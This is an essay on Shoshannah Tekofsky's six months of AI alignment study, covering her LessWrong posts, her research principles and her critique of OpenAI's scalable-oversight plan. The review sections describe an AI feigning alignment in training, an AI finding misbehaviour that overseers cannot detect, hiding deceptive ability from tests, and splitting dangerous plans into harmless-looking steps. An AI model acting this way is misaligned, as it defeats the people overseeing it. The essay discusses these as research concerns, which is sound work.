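# Shoshannah Tekofsky's six months of self-directed AI alignment study

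## How Tekofsky came to study AI alignment in 2022

*Research Principles for 6 Months of AI Alignment Studies* is an essay that Shoshannah Tekofsky, a computational psychologist, published on the website LessWrong on 2 December 2022. She had entered the field of AI alignment that summer and had received a research grant to study it. In the essay, written at the start of the six months, she commits to publishing unfinished thinking, trying unexplored directions, and keeping an overall picture of the problem in view. Only her later publications show whether she kept these commitments.

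AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train a system until its behaviour scores well on some measure, instead of writing its goals in by hand. A system can score well while having learned something other than what they wanted. This mismatch is a nuisance in a weak system, but many of the people Tekofsky was reading in 2022 thought it could be fatal in a system more capable than any human.

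LessWrong is a forum for long essays on reasoning and AI, and much of the debate about alignment took place there, outside academic journals. Readers vote on posts, and each post's score is called its karma. The Alignment Forum, a smaller sister site, publishes only alignment research. Tekofsky collected her posts from the grant period in *Research Journals*, a series on both sites that she described as notes from her "6 month journey skilling up in AI Safety". A period of study that prepares someone for research in a new field is usually called upskilling.

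A newcomer in 2022 soon heard that alignment was "pre-paradigmatic", an idea that goes back to the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Researchers in a mature science share a paradigm: they roughly agree on which questions matter, which methods to use and what would count as an answer. Alignment researchers did not yet agree on how to frame their central problem, so beginners had no standard course to take and nobody could say with authority which ideas were worthless. Tekofsky took this as an invitation. She reasoned that if nobody knew how to think about the problem, new ideas were especially valuable, and people from other disciplines were the best source of them.

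### From video games to *AGI Ruin*

Tekofsky's field was player modelling. Akash Wasil, who interviewed her later that year, mentions a master's degree in computer science and a PhD on modelling the players of video games. As Tekofsky describes the work, she built games that would trigger particular reward signals in players, logged what each person did, and used the logs to model that person as an agent. This work is plausibly relevant to alignment, where researchers also have to work out what an agent wants from what it does, but she did not claim that it was. She wrote that she had no idea whether her background made her more or less likely to have a useful thought, and that everyone should at least try.

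That modesty was some protection against a risk that a reader described in a comment on Akash's *7 traps that we think new alignment researchers often fall into*. The reader suggested that people who come from a successful career elsewhere may avoid several beginners' mistakes but then overrate how much their old field can explain.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) prompted Tekofsky to start reading about alignment. It lists reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or beyond the human level, would kill everyone. Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the subject, would count it as a success if an AGI carried out some huge engineering task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He argues that even this is out of reach with existing techniques, mainly because people have to get it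 right on the "first critical try". Scientists normally learn from failed attempts, and he thinks a hundred years of unlimited retries would be enough to solve alignment, but a failure with a sufficiently powerful system would leave nobody alive to try again. He also argues that one careful developer can't prevent this by holding back, because others will have the same capability a couple of years later.

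Tekofsky thought that either Yudkowsky was wrong and there was no problem, or he was right and she had to reconsider her priorities in life. A commenter objected that she had left out the most likely case, in which Yudkowsky could be wrong on several points and the danger could still be real but smaller than he believes. The difference affects what to work on, because a method that would help if the problem is moderately hard may be useless if it is hopeless, and vice versa. Tekofsky answered that she was not far enough along to judge who was right. She was describing what had motivated her, which was that being told a situation is hopeless makes her drop everything else and look for a solution.

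### "Naive Hypotheses on AI Alignment"

On 2 July 2022, after what she called a month of sporadic reading, Tekofsky posted "Naive Hypotheses on AI Alignment" on LessWrong. It was well received for a beginner's post, with 98 karma and 29 comments.

Tekofsky began with plenty of ideas for solving alignment, but they fell apart as she read. She suspected that she was also losing originality. In her view, beginners' ideas are mostly poor but owe little to existing thought, while experienced researchers have better ideas but have all read the same material and reason in similar ways, an effect she called cognitive contamination. Learning more would therefore make it harder for her to think of anything new, at a stage when the field needed novelty most. She decided to write down her naive ideas as they came while she kept studying. A stupid idea of hers might prompt somebody with more experience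 to think of a workable one, and she thought that made the effort worthwhile even if the chance was below one in a thousand.

The argument depends on the assumption that a beginner's ideas differ from the field's, but they may only be the ideas that most beginners have. Her four hypotheses are a fair test of that assumption.

She called the first "emotional empathy". She wrote that a small subset of people given absolute power would still try to make everyone's life better according to each person's own wishes. She proposed finding the trait responsible and building it into the reward function of an AGI, the measure that its training maximises. Her candidate was empathy that "hitches one's reward system to that of another organism". This idea drew the most discussion. One commenter doubted the premise, because power may change what a person values, and added that we might learn little about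 a machine from differences among humans. Tekofsky conceded that her intuition perhaps came from the Stanford prison experiment, which she believed later work had refuted. She then made a weaker claim, that the trait can be rare so long as it exists and engineers can recreate it. Somebody proposed studying lottery winners as a natural experiment in sudden power.

Another commenter thought empathy was the most promising route, since most other proposals looked like patches on a system that does not care about anyone. Someone replied with the example of an AGI that sterilises humanity to spare it all future suffering. The defender of empathy answered that the right kind means wanting others to get what they themselves want. That would rule out the sterilisation case, but the AGI would still have to trade off the wishes of people who want incompatible things. One reader pointed out that the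 hypothesis resembled researcher Steven Byrnes's existing work on brain-like AGI.

"Silo AI" borrows from the separation of powers in government. It would restrict each AGI to particular tasks and hardware, so that it could change nothing in the world without the cooperation of several other, independent AGIs. "Kill switch" borrows from the Cold War. It calls for a perfect switch that would destroy the whole sphere in which humans and AGI exist if humans judged that a massive failure had occurred. Both proposals conflict with arguments in the Yudkowsky essay that had led Tekofsky to the subject. Yudkowsky argues that limiting one's own system doesn't stop another developer from building an unlimited one six months later. He also describes a lost conflict with AGI as one in which everyone on Earth falls dead within the same second, which would leave no human to judge that a failure had occurred.

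Tekofsky used the term "human alignment" to move the problem from machines to people. She argued that any formula for human values comes out inconsistent because humans are inconsistent, so the way to solve AI alignment is to find out what humanity's alignment actually is. A commenter found the phrase odd and suggested "humanity's values" or a "collective utility function", meaning a single ranking of outcomes for everyone together. The proposal restates the difficulty more than it removes it, but it was the idea that lasted. Within a week she had posted further notes on what AI should be aligned to, and the question of what people want together leads to her later work on collective intelligence.

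At the end of the post, Tekofsky described corrigibility, roughly an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off, as the task of making an AI that is smarter than us at solving our problems and dumber than us at interpreting our goals. A commenter called this too narrow because it suits designs in which the AI is uncertain about what humans want, but not others, such as an AI that never gives up reward now for reward later and so has no motive to disable its off-switch. Tekofsky also wondered whether optimists and pessimists about AGI differ in personality, as voters of different parties do, in which case temperament could be distorting their forecasts.

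The four hypotheses did poorly as a source of new approaches, but posting them worked well as a way of learning. In one comment thread, Tekofsky got a pointer to related research, a reason to distrust one of her premises and a correction on corrigibility. Her method was not unusual. *Miscellaneous First-Pass Alignment Thoughts*, by another learner, cites advice from many people that writing down naive hypotheses is a good way to develop ideas and get feedback.

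### The interview with Akash Wasil

Akash published his interview with Tekofsky in late November 2022. He wrote in the introduction that she had started three months earlier, but she had already mentioned a month of reading in her July post, so they probably recorded the interview around the end of summer. By then she had spent a month in Berkeley, California, where many alignment researchers live, meeting as many of them as she could. She liked how quickly people there acted on a good idea, gathering to try it the following week.

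She had also received advice that she called "absolutely backward". Someone had told her to spend one or two years reading the existing literature and following the current authorities, then perhaps add something to one of their frames, and only then start on her own ideas.

Tekofsky gave Akash reasons that were not in the July post. She said that ideas in a young field can go unexplored for ordinary reasons. People assume that only a genius could explore them, but that is true of only some. Everybody may think an idea is so obvious that somebody else must be working on it. The community may have decided that it isn't smart, so nobody wants to be seen taking it seriously, or it may simply sound ridiculous. She therefore thought that anyone who takes up the problem has a responsibility to explore the part of the solution space they can reach and to worry less about status. Her example was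 imaginary numbers. She said their discoverer found them so absurd that he never published, and that his notes turned up a century or two after his death. In fact, Gerolamo Cardano published square roots of negative numbers in 1545, though he dismissed them as useless. This arguably supports her point better, because later mathematicians could build on his work.

She also claimed that a community can filter out crazy ideas more easily than it can generate inspiration. That is probably true of any single idea, but the filtering falls on a small number of experienced people. Yudkowsky opens *AGI Ruin* by complaining that newcomers each want a different objection answered first, and that some are loudly upset when he does not start with theirs.

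Tekofsky was much stricter about intuitions than about dumb ideas. Akash remarked that people often explain disagreements between leading researchers by saying that they have different intuitions, such as about the relevance of evolution. She called intuition "your feelings in a lab coat". In her view, it can suggest where to look, but it doesn't have much place in a scientific discussion until it becomes a testable hypothesis or rests on reasoning. Until then, the two sides have only agreed to disagree. She could consistently welcome dumb ideas and reject bare hunches, as long as people stated the dumb ideas clearly enough for others to refute. The July exchange about absolute power had gone roughly that way.

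By the time of the interview, Tekofsky was no longer following her curiosity down every path. She had turned to what she called a top-down approach, which meant first asking what the alignment problem is, then building her own model of it and using that to choose what to work on. In her model, people must decide what they want from an AI, communicate it, and make sure that the AI has adopted that goal and isn't just pretending during training until it is powerful enough to do harm. They must get this right on the first attempt, while companies and governments race one another.

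Most of this is close to *AGI Ruin*. The single attempt, the race and the AI that feigns good behaviour are all on Yudkowsky's list. After a few months of study, she understood the problem much better, but her account of it had also moved close to that of the first author she read, as her worry about contamination would predict. The first layer was more her own. She thought researchers were trying to solve alignment for every possible goal, when they needed to solve it only for the goals people would actually give an AGI, which would narrow the search. *AGI Ruin* gives a reason to expect less from this idea. Yudkowsky is asking only for an AI that reliably doesn't kill everyone, not one with exactly the right human values, and he thinks nobody knows how to achieve even that. A shorter list of goals does not help with this problem.

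### The case for reading first

The best argument for the advice she rejected is that many naive proposals fail for reasons already in print. Yudkowsky gives two tests that rule out many of them. One is to ask how the proposal would align a system powerful enough to stop everybody else from building a dangerous AGI. The other is to ask what training it involves, and why behaviour learned under safe conditions would carry over to dangerous ones. The "emotional empathy" proposal fails the second test because Tekofsky never describes the training. A newcomer who knows such tests can discard in an afternoon an idea that might otherwise take a month. Tekofsky herself said in December that her greatest worry was that about a quarter of the dead ends she explored would turn out to have been obvious to her peers.

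This is a good argument for reading early, but a weaker one for reading for two years before writing anything, because a beginner who publishes gets the same objections from commenters, aimed at the actual mistake. Some of her readers took this view in July. One quoted the *Alignment Research Field Guide*, which warns that there is always more to learn and that people who plan to study first and contribute later end up collecting information for its own sake. It recommends going back to the papers when one's own questions require it. Tekofsky had never proposed to stop reading, so she and her adviser disagreed only about the order of reading and writing, and she had the better case.

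Full-time study also takes money, and by December she reported a research grant. Funders were then paying many people to make similar moves. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on sixteen months of grants by the charitable Long-Term Future Fund, lists $60,000 for a philosopher's year of retraining, $70,000 for six months spent surveying alignment research and starting to contribute, and $4,524 for six months of self-study on machine learning and what cognitive science might offer AI safety. The fund says it makes upskilling grants because people who do such research become more knowledgeable and may change careers to pursue it fully.

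## The three promises of December 2022

Tekofsky starts her essay with the story of Nicholas Perry, a YouTuber she had read about that summer. According to *The Perils of Audience Capture*, by the blogger Gurwinder, Perry began in 2016, aged 24, with videos of himself playing the violin and praising veganism, which hardly anyone watched. A year later he gave up veganism, citing his health, and started filming himself eating while chatting to the camera. These videos attracted viewers, who dared him in the comments to eat more. Eventually he was eating entire fast-food menus in one sitting as a loud, abrasive character called Nikocado Avocado, and had more than six million subscribers.

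Gurwinder calls this audience capture, in which an audience's approval gradually reshapes a person's behaviour and values. He thinks it works because people form their identity partly by imagining how others see them. Online, those others are strangers who pay most attention to outlandish behaviour. Influencers therefore exaggerate whatever is odd about them until the exaggeration becomes their brand, and after that anything milder looks fake, even to them.

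Tekofsky retells the case in terms of reward. Each video compromised Perry's values slightly but brought a large reward, so each one was worth making, and by the end he no longer cared about health, veganism or the violin. She compares this to a thought experiment well known on LessWrong, in which someone offers Gandhi money to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to commit murder. He might take one pill, but that would make him slightly more willing to take the next. She worried that approval would similarly steer new alignment researchers, and that they would find it hard to notice.

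She also took her remedy from Gurwinder, which was to decide in advance who you want to be and hold your later behaviour to it. She therefore made three promises for the six months, which she called research principles. (In 2023 she chose different ones for her next research agenda, *United We Align*.) A commenter remarked that she was trying to align herself, and asked what was aligning what with what. The best answer is probably that Tekofsky in December 2022, when she had little standing in the field to protect, was binding her later self, who might have more.

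Tekofsky leaves out the second half of Gurwinder's method, which was to choose his audience by posting about so many subjects that only open-minded people would want to follow him. He suspects that his readers still influence him, but in a direction he likes. Tekofsky got some of the same benefit by publishing her promises, since readers who know she has promised to show her confusions are more likely to welcome them.

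In September 2024 Perry appeared in a new video, much thinner. Tran (2024), in the student newspaper column *Second Take*, took this as a demonstration of how inauthentic internet celebrity is. Gurwinder had written that Perry seemed beyond saving, and Tekofsky that he had essentially become a different person. Both probably overstated how completely an audience can change a person. But Tekofsky's worry doesn't depend on that claim, because a researcher can waste six months on popular topics without any change of personality.

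### Transparency

The first promise was to publish her unfinished work, including confusions that made her look bad and reasoning that readers might dispute. Tekofsky says she promised this because she did not know whether she was the right person for the grant. She felt motivated and knew which of her skills were relevant. But in such a new field, nobody could say what distinguishes the people who make breakthroughs, so she could not check whether she had it.

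People have proposed answers since. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay by the researcher John Wentworth, lists creativity, the ability to connect details to large structures, and a belief that more is possible than others assume. These qualities are hard to judge in oneself, and Tekofsky distrusted self-assessment because people believe what they would like to be true. She wanted the right people working on alignment, whether or not she was one of them, and preferred to write down her work and let others judge it.

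She accepted that this would produce clutter. In return, readers could evaluate the work itself instead of mostly comparing how well people present themselves. That is a good trade for a funder or possible collaborator deciding about her, but a worse one for someone who just wants to learn about alignment. Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what an AI model does from its internal workings. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) tells researchers to compress a finished project into a few claims, because readers won't take away more than that.

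Publishing everything has a more awkward problem, because it could expose Tekofsky to the audience capture described at the start of the essay. Karma gives every entry in a LessWrong journal a public rating, and Perry's audience captured him through small, frequent rewards. The promise does stop Tekofsky from hiding her failures and showing only what people liked, but it doesn't protect her choice of what to work on next. On LessWrong, that choice would probably drift toward subjects that readers were already discussing, which is where she least wanted to go. Candour can also become an act, because a writer who is praised for admitting confusion has a reason to keep professing it.

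If Tekofsky kept a private journal, she would avoid the ratings but also lose the corrections. She got a small one on this post, when a reader found one of the pictures so disturbing that it distracted from the text. She had reacted the same way but assumed nobody else would, and she said she would remove the picture.

### Exploration

The second promise was to try new research paths and document them as she went. Tekofsky distrusted retrospectives because memory is selective and people tell a neater story than what happened. A journal keeps more of the untidy details that few people would remember to put in a retrospective. *Thomas Kwa's research journal*, another alignment researcher's public log, has an entry in which Kwa notes that a colleague is still on vacation and that he can't make sense of some benchmark code in a reasonable amount of time. Tekofsky conceded that journals are full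 of dead ends and lack hindsight, but readers who find too little in them can stop reading.

She also wanted to save other people from repeating her failures. She sorted the possible results of her six months by whether a path is useful and whether it is already known, and guessed how likely each result was under two strategies. The table shows both sets of guesses.

| Result | Aiming for unknown paths | Aiming for known paths |
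|---|---|---|
| Known and useful (joins an existing path) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Known and useless (repeats an existing dead end) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Unknown and useful (discovers a new path) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Unknown and useless (discovers a new dead end) | 0.6 | 0.09 |

She offered these numbers to convey her intuitions and said they reflected her mind more than reality. She guessed that aiming for known paths leads to something useful 81% of the time, and aiming for unknown paths 20%. But aiming for unknown paths is, by her guesses, ten times as likely to lead to a new useful one. She chose that strategy, although she thought a new dead end was the most likely result. She argued that while the field is pre-paradigmatic, people should value a new dead end as highly as progress on a known useful path, especially since nobody can be sure that the known paths are useful.

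The 0.1 probability for a new useful path looks like the most doubtful number. At one point she describes this result as a huge breakthrough that no one had considered. A one in ten chance of that within six months would be far too optimistic for anybody, and in July she had been content with odds below one in a thousand that an idea of hers would help someone. In the table she calls it only "a new path", which makes the 0.1 more believable, but a new path is worth much less than a breakthrough.

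### What a dead end is worth

Tekofsky did not work out which strategy her numbers favour. The following calculation uses her probabilities but is not hers. Let a known useful path be worth 1 and a known dead end 0. Call the worth of a new useful path V and the worth of a new dead end D. The expected worth of each strategy is then:

- aiming for unknown paths: 0.1 + 0.1V + 0.6D
- aiming for known paths: 0.8 + 0.01V + 0.09D

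Aiming for the unknown is better when 0.09V + 0.51D is greater than 0.70. If a new dead end is worth as much as a known useful path, as Tekofsky says, then D is 1 and V has to exceed about 2.1. If it is worth half as much, V has to exceed about 4.9, and if it is worth nothing, about 7.8.

So a lot depends on D. A record of a dead end helps only people who would otherwise have gone the same way, and who find the record and believe it. It isn't clear that many would find it. The seven posts in Tekofsky's *Research Journals* have 21 comments in total, fewer than the 29 on her single post from July. But comments are a poor measure of readership, and somebody with the same idea might find the right entry years later.

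The bigger problem is that when a beginner gives up on an idea after a few weeks, readers of her journal often can't tell whether the idea was bad or she missed the way to make it work. In *My Research Process*, the second post in his series, Nanda (2025) reports only positive feedback for publishing negative results. But he is talking about experiments, and a careful experiment can give good evidence that a method fails, while an abandoned line of thought usually can't.

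A researcher also learns from reaching a dead end, whether or not anyone reads about it. Nanda thinks this learning is most of the value of anything a beginner does. But people learn on known paths too, so if they learn equally much whatever the result, this doesn't strengthen the case for unknown paths.

D is therefore probably well below 1, so V must be perhaps five or more to justify Tekofsky's choice. In a field with no agreed route to its goal, one new useful direction could well be worth five times what another beginner adds to an old one. Her bet looks reasonable if she has one chance in ten of finding such a direction, as she estimates, but poor on slightly more pessimistic numbers. If the chance is really one in fifty, and the difference is added to the chance of a new dead end, V has to exceed 11 even when D is 1, and 70 when D is 0.

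She also might not find out soon which result she had reached. Nanda writes in a later post on research taste that a researcher can wait months for feedback on whether an idea was good, and Tekofsky had six months in total.

### Paradigmicity

Tekofsky's third promise was to work toward an overall model of alignment that shows how each piece of her work helps solve it. It is the only one of the three that she says she would strongly recommend to all new alignment researchers. One of the mistakes she most feared was getting absorbed in a single problem and losing track of the rest. The model was for her own use, unlike a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, which a whole field shares.

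Her first reason was that she suspected intuitive leaps are key to solving alignment and come more easily to someone who keeps the whole problem in mind. In such a leap, a person senses that A and B must be connected without being able to name any steps between them, then looks for the steps, which sometimes don't exist. This was the only use for intuition she had allowed in her interview.

Her second reason is that a map lets you measure progress. She wanted to be able to explain promptly, from start to finish, how a method she had spent the last month on might matter to solving alignment. Otherwise she feared getting lost in subproblems that were merely fun.

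Akash and Thomas Larsen had given newcomers similar advice in their September 2022 list of seven traps. They warn against spending months on a project without a theory of change, an account of how the work leads to the final goal. They also warn against joining a senior researcher's agenda without understanding what it is for. They suggest trying to solve the whole problem by proposing a solution, breaking it, patching it and repeating. The solutions will probably be bad, but the exercise shows which obstacles keep coming back.

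Akash and Larsen also warn, as Tekofsky does not, that someone who needs a clear story from start to finish before doing anything may end up doing nothing. This happened to the LessWrong user Loppukilpailija. *Part 2*, Loppukilpailija's self-declared rant about the site's research culture, describes how calls to attack the hard core of alignment first had led to "doing nothing or something just tangentially related". A research programme changed Loppukilpailija's mind. The researchers there built on earlier work, ran experiments and tried to leave things marginally better, and people to carry out ideas were much scarcer than the ideas themselves.

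### Starting with a map or with an experiment

Nanda's account of research suggests why demanding a full map could hold beginners back. He divides a project into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up. In his experience, junior researchers often get stuck while exploring because they think they should already have a clear goal and an obvious next step. The aim at that stage is only to gain information, by running many quick experiments and following one's curiosity. He recommends relying on a mentor to choose the problem for the first project or two. Judgement about which problems matter comes later, with practice, so a beginner who tries to draw the map first is starting with one of the hardest skills.

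Tekofsky also promised to explore, but she meant a slower process, in which a researcher may write an essay and wait for someone to find the flaw. Nanda's explorer gets results from a model within hours. He says that he wrote his advice for mechanistic interpretability and hopes it applies to other empirical fields with short feedback loops. Much of what Tekofsky worked on in 2022 lacked such feedback. For example, she couldn't run a quick experiment to find out what people should want from an AI. Nanda's advice is less useful for questions like that, and a map is one of the few ways to notice that you have gone off course.

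Experienced researchers also lose direction. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team wrote that it had progressed much more slowly than it could have, and that it should have judged the technique by whether it helped with tasks that mattered, not by technical scores such as approximation error. The team now starts its focused projects from a theory of change and gives curiosity-driven exploration a time limit, ideally two weeks. This is close to Tekofsky's third promise, but the team also requires every project to have a concrete task on which it can visibly fail. Tekofsky had no such requirement in December 2022, and a map of where a piece of work belongs doesn't show whether the work is any good.

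One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the whole approach. He argued that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. If he is right, it is hard for Tekofsky to keep both her second promise, to seek discoveries that nobody has anticipated, and her third, to explain what they are for.

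Her wording suggests how she would reply. Tekofsky commits only to "working toward" a coherent paradigm, which lets her begin exploring before she has one but also makes the promise very hard to break. She also asks herself to explain how a method may matter, which is much easier than proving that it will. Read this way, her promises would let a beginner start a small project with a rough understanding and revise it afterwards, which would conflict little with Nanda's advice or the list of seven traps.

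## What the six months produced

Tekofsky described her *Research Journals* as weekly notes, but the series has only seven posts, including the essay with the three promises. If she listed them in the order she wrote them, six came out in the first eight weeks, by 28 January 2023. The table gives their LessWrong scores in February 2026 and Tekofsky's earlier scores on the Alignment Forum, where only members' votes count.

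| Post | LessWrong karma | Comments | Alignment Forum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Principles for 6 Months of AI Alignment Studies | 23 | 3 | 5 |
| Three Alignment Schemas & Their Problems | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| Loose Threads on Intelligence | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| Optimizing Human Collective Intelligence to Align AI | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| Reflections on Deception & Generality in Scalable Oversight | 53 | 7 | 22 |
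| A Simple Alignment Typology | 34 | 2 | 8 |
| Short Notes on Research Process | 21 | 0 | 5 |

The fifth post, a review of OpenAI's plan for solving alignment, got the most karma on both sites. But karma measures approval, and people on LessWrong were already arguing about that plan. Another user's review of it, from 30 December, had 55 karma, almost the same as hers.

### Three weeks on the nature of intelligence

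Tekofsky spent most of December asking what intelligence is. She completed Fast.AI, an online course in deep learning, in two weeks and then worked on the question from scratch, looking things up as she went. She began *Loose Threads on Intelligence* (2022), posted on 24 December, by admitting that after three weeks she had no coherent answer and wanted to pursue a different question.

Her main idea was that intelligence means finding a path from the current state of the world to a desired one. She saw this as a kind of optimisation, which can be done well or badly, so she put evolution, humans and future AI on one scale. She also sorted optimisers by how they are built. A tree growing toward the light is mechanical and can't learn. A person with pen and paper is computational and can learn, but can't be divided and still function. A flock of birds is collective and keeps working when split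 in two. She said she had made these categories up and that a proper framework probably existed.

A second thread was about teaching an AI what people want. She reasoned that neural networks can encode any computable function, and that human brain activity is a computable function that contains our ranking of possible outcomes, so a neural network can encode that ranking. She then made what she labelled a "MAGIC LEAP" to the claim that an aligned AGI is one that has learned how our ranking applies to states of the world.

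The leap leaves two difficulties unaddressed. Even if some network could represent human preferences, training may not find it. An AI could also know exactly what people want without caring about it, as a skilled con artist does. Leon Lang, who commented on the post at length, asked whether she meant an AI that tries to steer toward the outcomes we would rate highly. She said yes, which resolves the second difficulty by definition but leaves open how to build such an AI.

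Tekofsky saw that preferences would be hard to measure. People often act against their own interests, and averaging over many people removes random errors but not systematic ones. Lang agreed and pointed her to an existing argument that behaviour alone can't reveal values, because the same action could come from someone who wants the result and acts sensibly or from someone who wants the opposite and acts badly. She had considered measuring preferences directly in the brain but worried that measuring them would change them, and Lang doubted that there were any there to measure.

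She also noticed that much of what people value comes from how they interpret an experience. Childbirth is painful, but many people find it deeply meaningful. She thought an AGI would have to simulate whole people to reproduce such judgements exactly, and the simulations could suffer as much as we do. So she gave up on copying human preferences into an AGI and concluded that it should do what people say rather than what they seem to want. This led her back to corrigibility, which she had discussed in July.

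She made one good prediction in the third thread, that language models would reach AGI before models trained only on images. She reasoned that language is a compressed description of the world that already contains relations between abstract things. The most capable general systems did develop from language models, although they now take in images too.

Tekofsky had feared that about a quarter of her dead ends would be obvious to her peers. Judging by this post, the more common problem seems to have been that others had already taken her ideas further. Lang told her that her idea of imagination as a way of reusing past experience was close to the basis of a family of learning algorithms. For her questions about where values come from, he recommended shard theory, an existing account of how rewards shape human values, and she added it to her reading list.

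### OpenAI's plan

Tekofsky wrote her most successful post, published on 28 January 2023, to test her own skill. She thought reviewing alignment strategies would test her understanding of them, just as reviewing other people's experiments tests whether you understand experimental design. Rob Bensinger, on behalf of Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, had just challenged AI safety researchers to review OpenAI's alignment plan, written by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu.

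The plan starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This stops working when the outputs become too difficult for people to judge. OpenAI's answer was a form of scalable oversight, which means using AI assistants to help people judge AI work that is too hard for them to judge alone. It drew on two techniques:

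- In recursive reward modelling, people train assistants with human feedback, and the assistants then help them rate the next AI, for example by pointing out errors.
- In iterated distillation and amplification, copies of an AI each do part of a hard task, and developers train a new AI to produce the combined result by itself.

People would use this help to oversee an AI that does alignment research. OpenAI hoped that this AI could be fairly narrow, meaning good at the job without being generally intelligent. Tekofsky stressed that OpenAI meant to work on all the stages at once.

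She praised the company for publishing the plan and believed it would immediately switch to a better one if somebody offered it. She had hoped to find a decisive argument for or against the plan, but Leike had already answered nearly every objection on his blog. She saw plenty of problems with the plan, chose the two she considered most important, and added two she hadn't seen anyone discuss.

### An AI that outgrows its overseers

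The first problem was that people must catch and correct bad behaviour at every stage while the AI gets smarter. If they penalise one way of misbehaving, training may push the AI to the most similar way that they haven't noticed, which LessWrong users call the "nearest unblocked strategy". Eventually it would find one that people can't detect. Tekofsky understood the authors to expect that the researcher AI would supply new alignment techniques quickly enough, and that the assistants would help people spot any mistake. She asked how anyone would know that the assistants were still aligned, or smart enough to notice if the target AI was misaligned.

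This is a serious objection because the plan needs trustworthy assistants to establish that the next AI is trustworthy. The plan could still work if each generation is only slightly more capable than its overseers and they can check it thoroughly, but small errors might then add up over the generations. Erik Jenner, one of three people who read Tekofsky's draft, made an argument about accumulating errors. She mentioned it in a footnote but kept it out of the analysis because she hadn't thought of it herself. Leaving it out made the review weaker, but it was the right choice for a test of her ability.

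As a remedy, Tekofsky proposed measuring how close an AI is to being able to deceive people. OpenAI already had a measure of the gap between a model's ability to spot a flawed answer and its ability to explain the flaw. She suggested developing more such measures and setting a cut-off at which developers would stop and start again. This could work if the ability to deceive grows gradually, as she assumed, but it would fail if a model learned to hide that ability from the test.

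### Whether alignment research needs general intelligence

Tekofsky's second problem was that an AI able to make breakthroughs in alignment would need general intelligence, and she thought nobody could safely build such an AI without solving alignment first. By general intelligence she meant the ability to apply many operations to many kinds of input. Someone who can add apples can also add boats or mathematical functions, and after learning subtraction can try it on all of them. She argued that new ideas come from bringing an operation from one field into another. Nobody knows in advance which field has the operation alignment needs, so the AI would need access to many fields. If it knew only the relevant mathematics, it would speed up the work without contributing any insight.

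One commenter disagreed and described two narrow systems that could still produce new ideas. The first would have only ideas that humans could have, but it would think ten thousand times faster and so reach some that people wouldn't otherwise have had by 2050. The second would be superhuman at producing ideas but poor at filtering them, which people would do instead. The commenter admitted having no strong model of how thinking works and said that somebody who did might find this unrealistic. When Tekofsky asked what counted as a new idea, the commenter included new subproblems, proposals, useful code and ways to choose between approaches. Narrow AI can obviously help with ideas in that broad sense, but Tekofsky probably meant the rarer kind that changes how people see the whole problem.

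By late 2026, AI systems had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics and were doing a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, which suggests insight as well as speed. But most of the work came from general-purpose models trained on text from almost every field, which fits her view that new ideas need breadth. She seems less right about the order of events, because companies built and used these systems while their alignment methods were still imperfect, though this doesn't settle whether doing so was safe. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a proof, and there is no comparable check for most alignment proposals. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers such automation especially important and tries to clarify the different ways it can fail.

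Tekofsky also saw two dangers in trying a narrow AI first and stopping if it didn't work. The first is that unfounded optimism at one company makes the risk look smaller, and competitors then lower their standards to keep up. The second is that developers might not stop. If the researcher AI produced nothing useful, they would be under enormous commercial pressure to keep adding a little more training data. She wanted OpenAI to say in advance how general was too general. This is the best argument in the review because it holds even if she was wrong about where ideas come from.

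### Splitting tasks and judging results

The third concern was about dividing a task into pieces that people can check. Some tasks may not divide safely at all, and when a task is too complex for people to grasp, they may be unable to find a safe division even if one exists. For example, each step of a plan could look harmless even though the combination was dangerous. Repeating the process wouldn't obviously help, because the overseers wouldn't know what they had missed, and the most informative tests would need an AI already close to AGI.

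She herself objected that people safely run large software packages that nobody fully understands. This example is weaker than it looks, since people keep finding serious security holes in such packages. She also noted that a magic trick can fool people who would understand it at once if someone explained it. So being able to understand a task isn't enough for safety either, but she still thought people would miss far more in tasks they couldn't understand. She had found no discussion of her question in the literature. The research organisation Ought had been studying a similar question since about 2018, whether people can solve hard problems by dividing them into small pieces, but hers was specifically about safety.

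Her last concern was that the whole plan relies on judging a solution being easier than producing one. Tekofsky doubted that this holds where human preferences matter, though it often does in mathematics. She compared two ways of choosing how to spend a free evening. You can sit quietly until you notice what you want to do, or go down a menu of activities until one seems good enough. She suspected that the menu leads to choices people endorse less. An AI that proposes solutions gives people such a menu, and its suggestions could gradually shift what they want.

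She supported this with priming, in which a stimulus unconsciously changes a person's later responses, and called it thoroughly researched. By 2023, several famous studies of priming's effects on behaviour had failed to replicate, so it was a poor choice of evidence. Her December post had a better example. A film recommender learns mostly from ratings of films it recommended, so its suggestions shape the data about what people like.

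Another reader gave her an even better example. The reader noted that several people had independently thought of scalable oversight, so the idea was evidently easy to come up with, but researchers still couldn't agree on whether it would work. If an AI had proposed it, would anyone be confident in their verdict? This extends her objection from preferences to alignment research, and the plan doesn't easily resolve it, because an AI doing alignment research would presumably produce many proposals that are just as hard to judge.

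### A typology of alignment researchers

While writing the review, Tekofsky kept thinking about why the people in the debate disagreed. Her reviewers helped her see that she had two documents, and she published the second on the same day. Tekofsky's *A Simple Alignment Typology* (2023) sorts views on AI risk into five clusters, from most to least optimistic:

- Sceptics don't expect AGI in any relevant time frame.
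- Humanists think humanity will manage fairly easily, by coordinating or by solving the problem directly.
- Empiricists think the problem is hard and AGI is near, so people must experiment and accept some risk from building more capable systems.
- Rationalists agree that it is hard and near, but want to work out as much as possible before making AI more capable.
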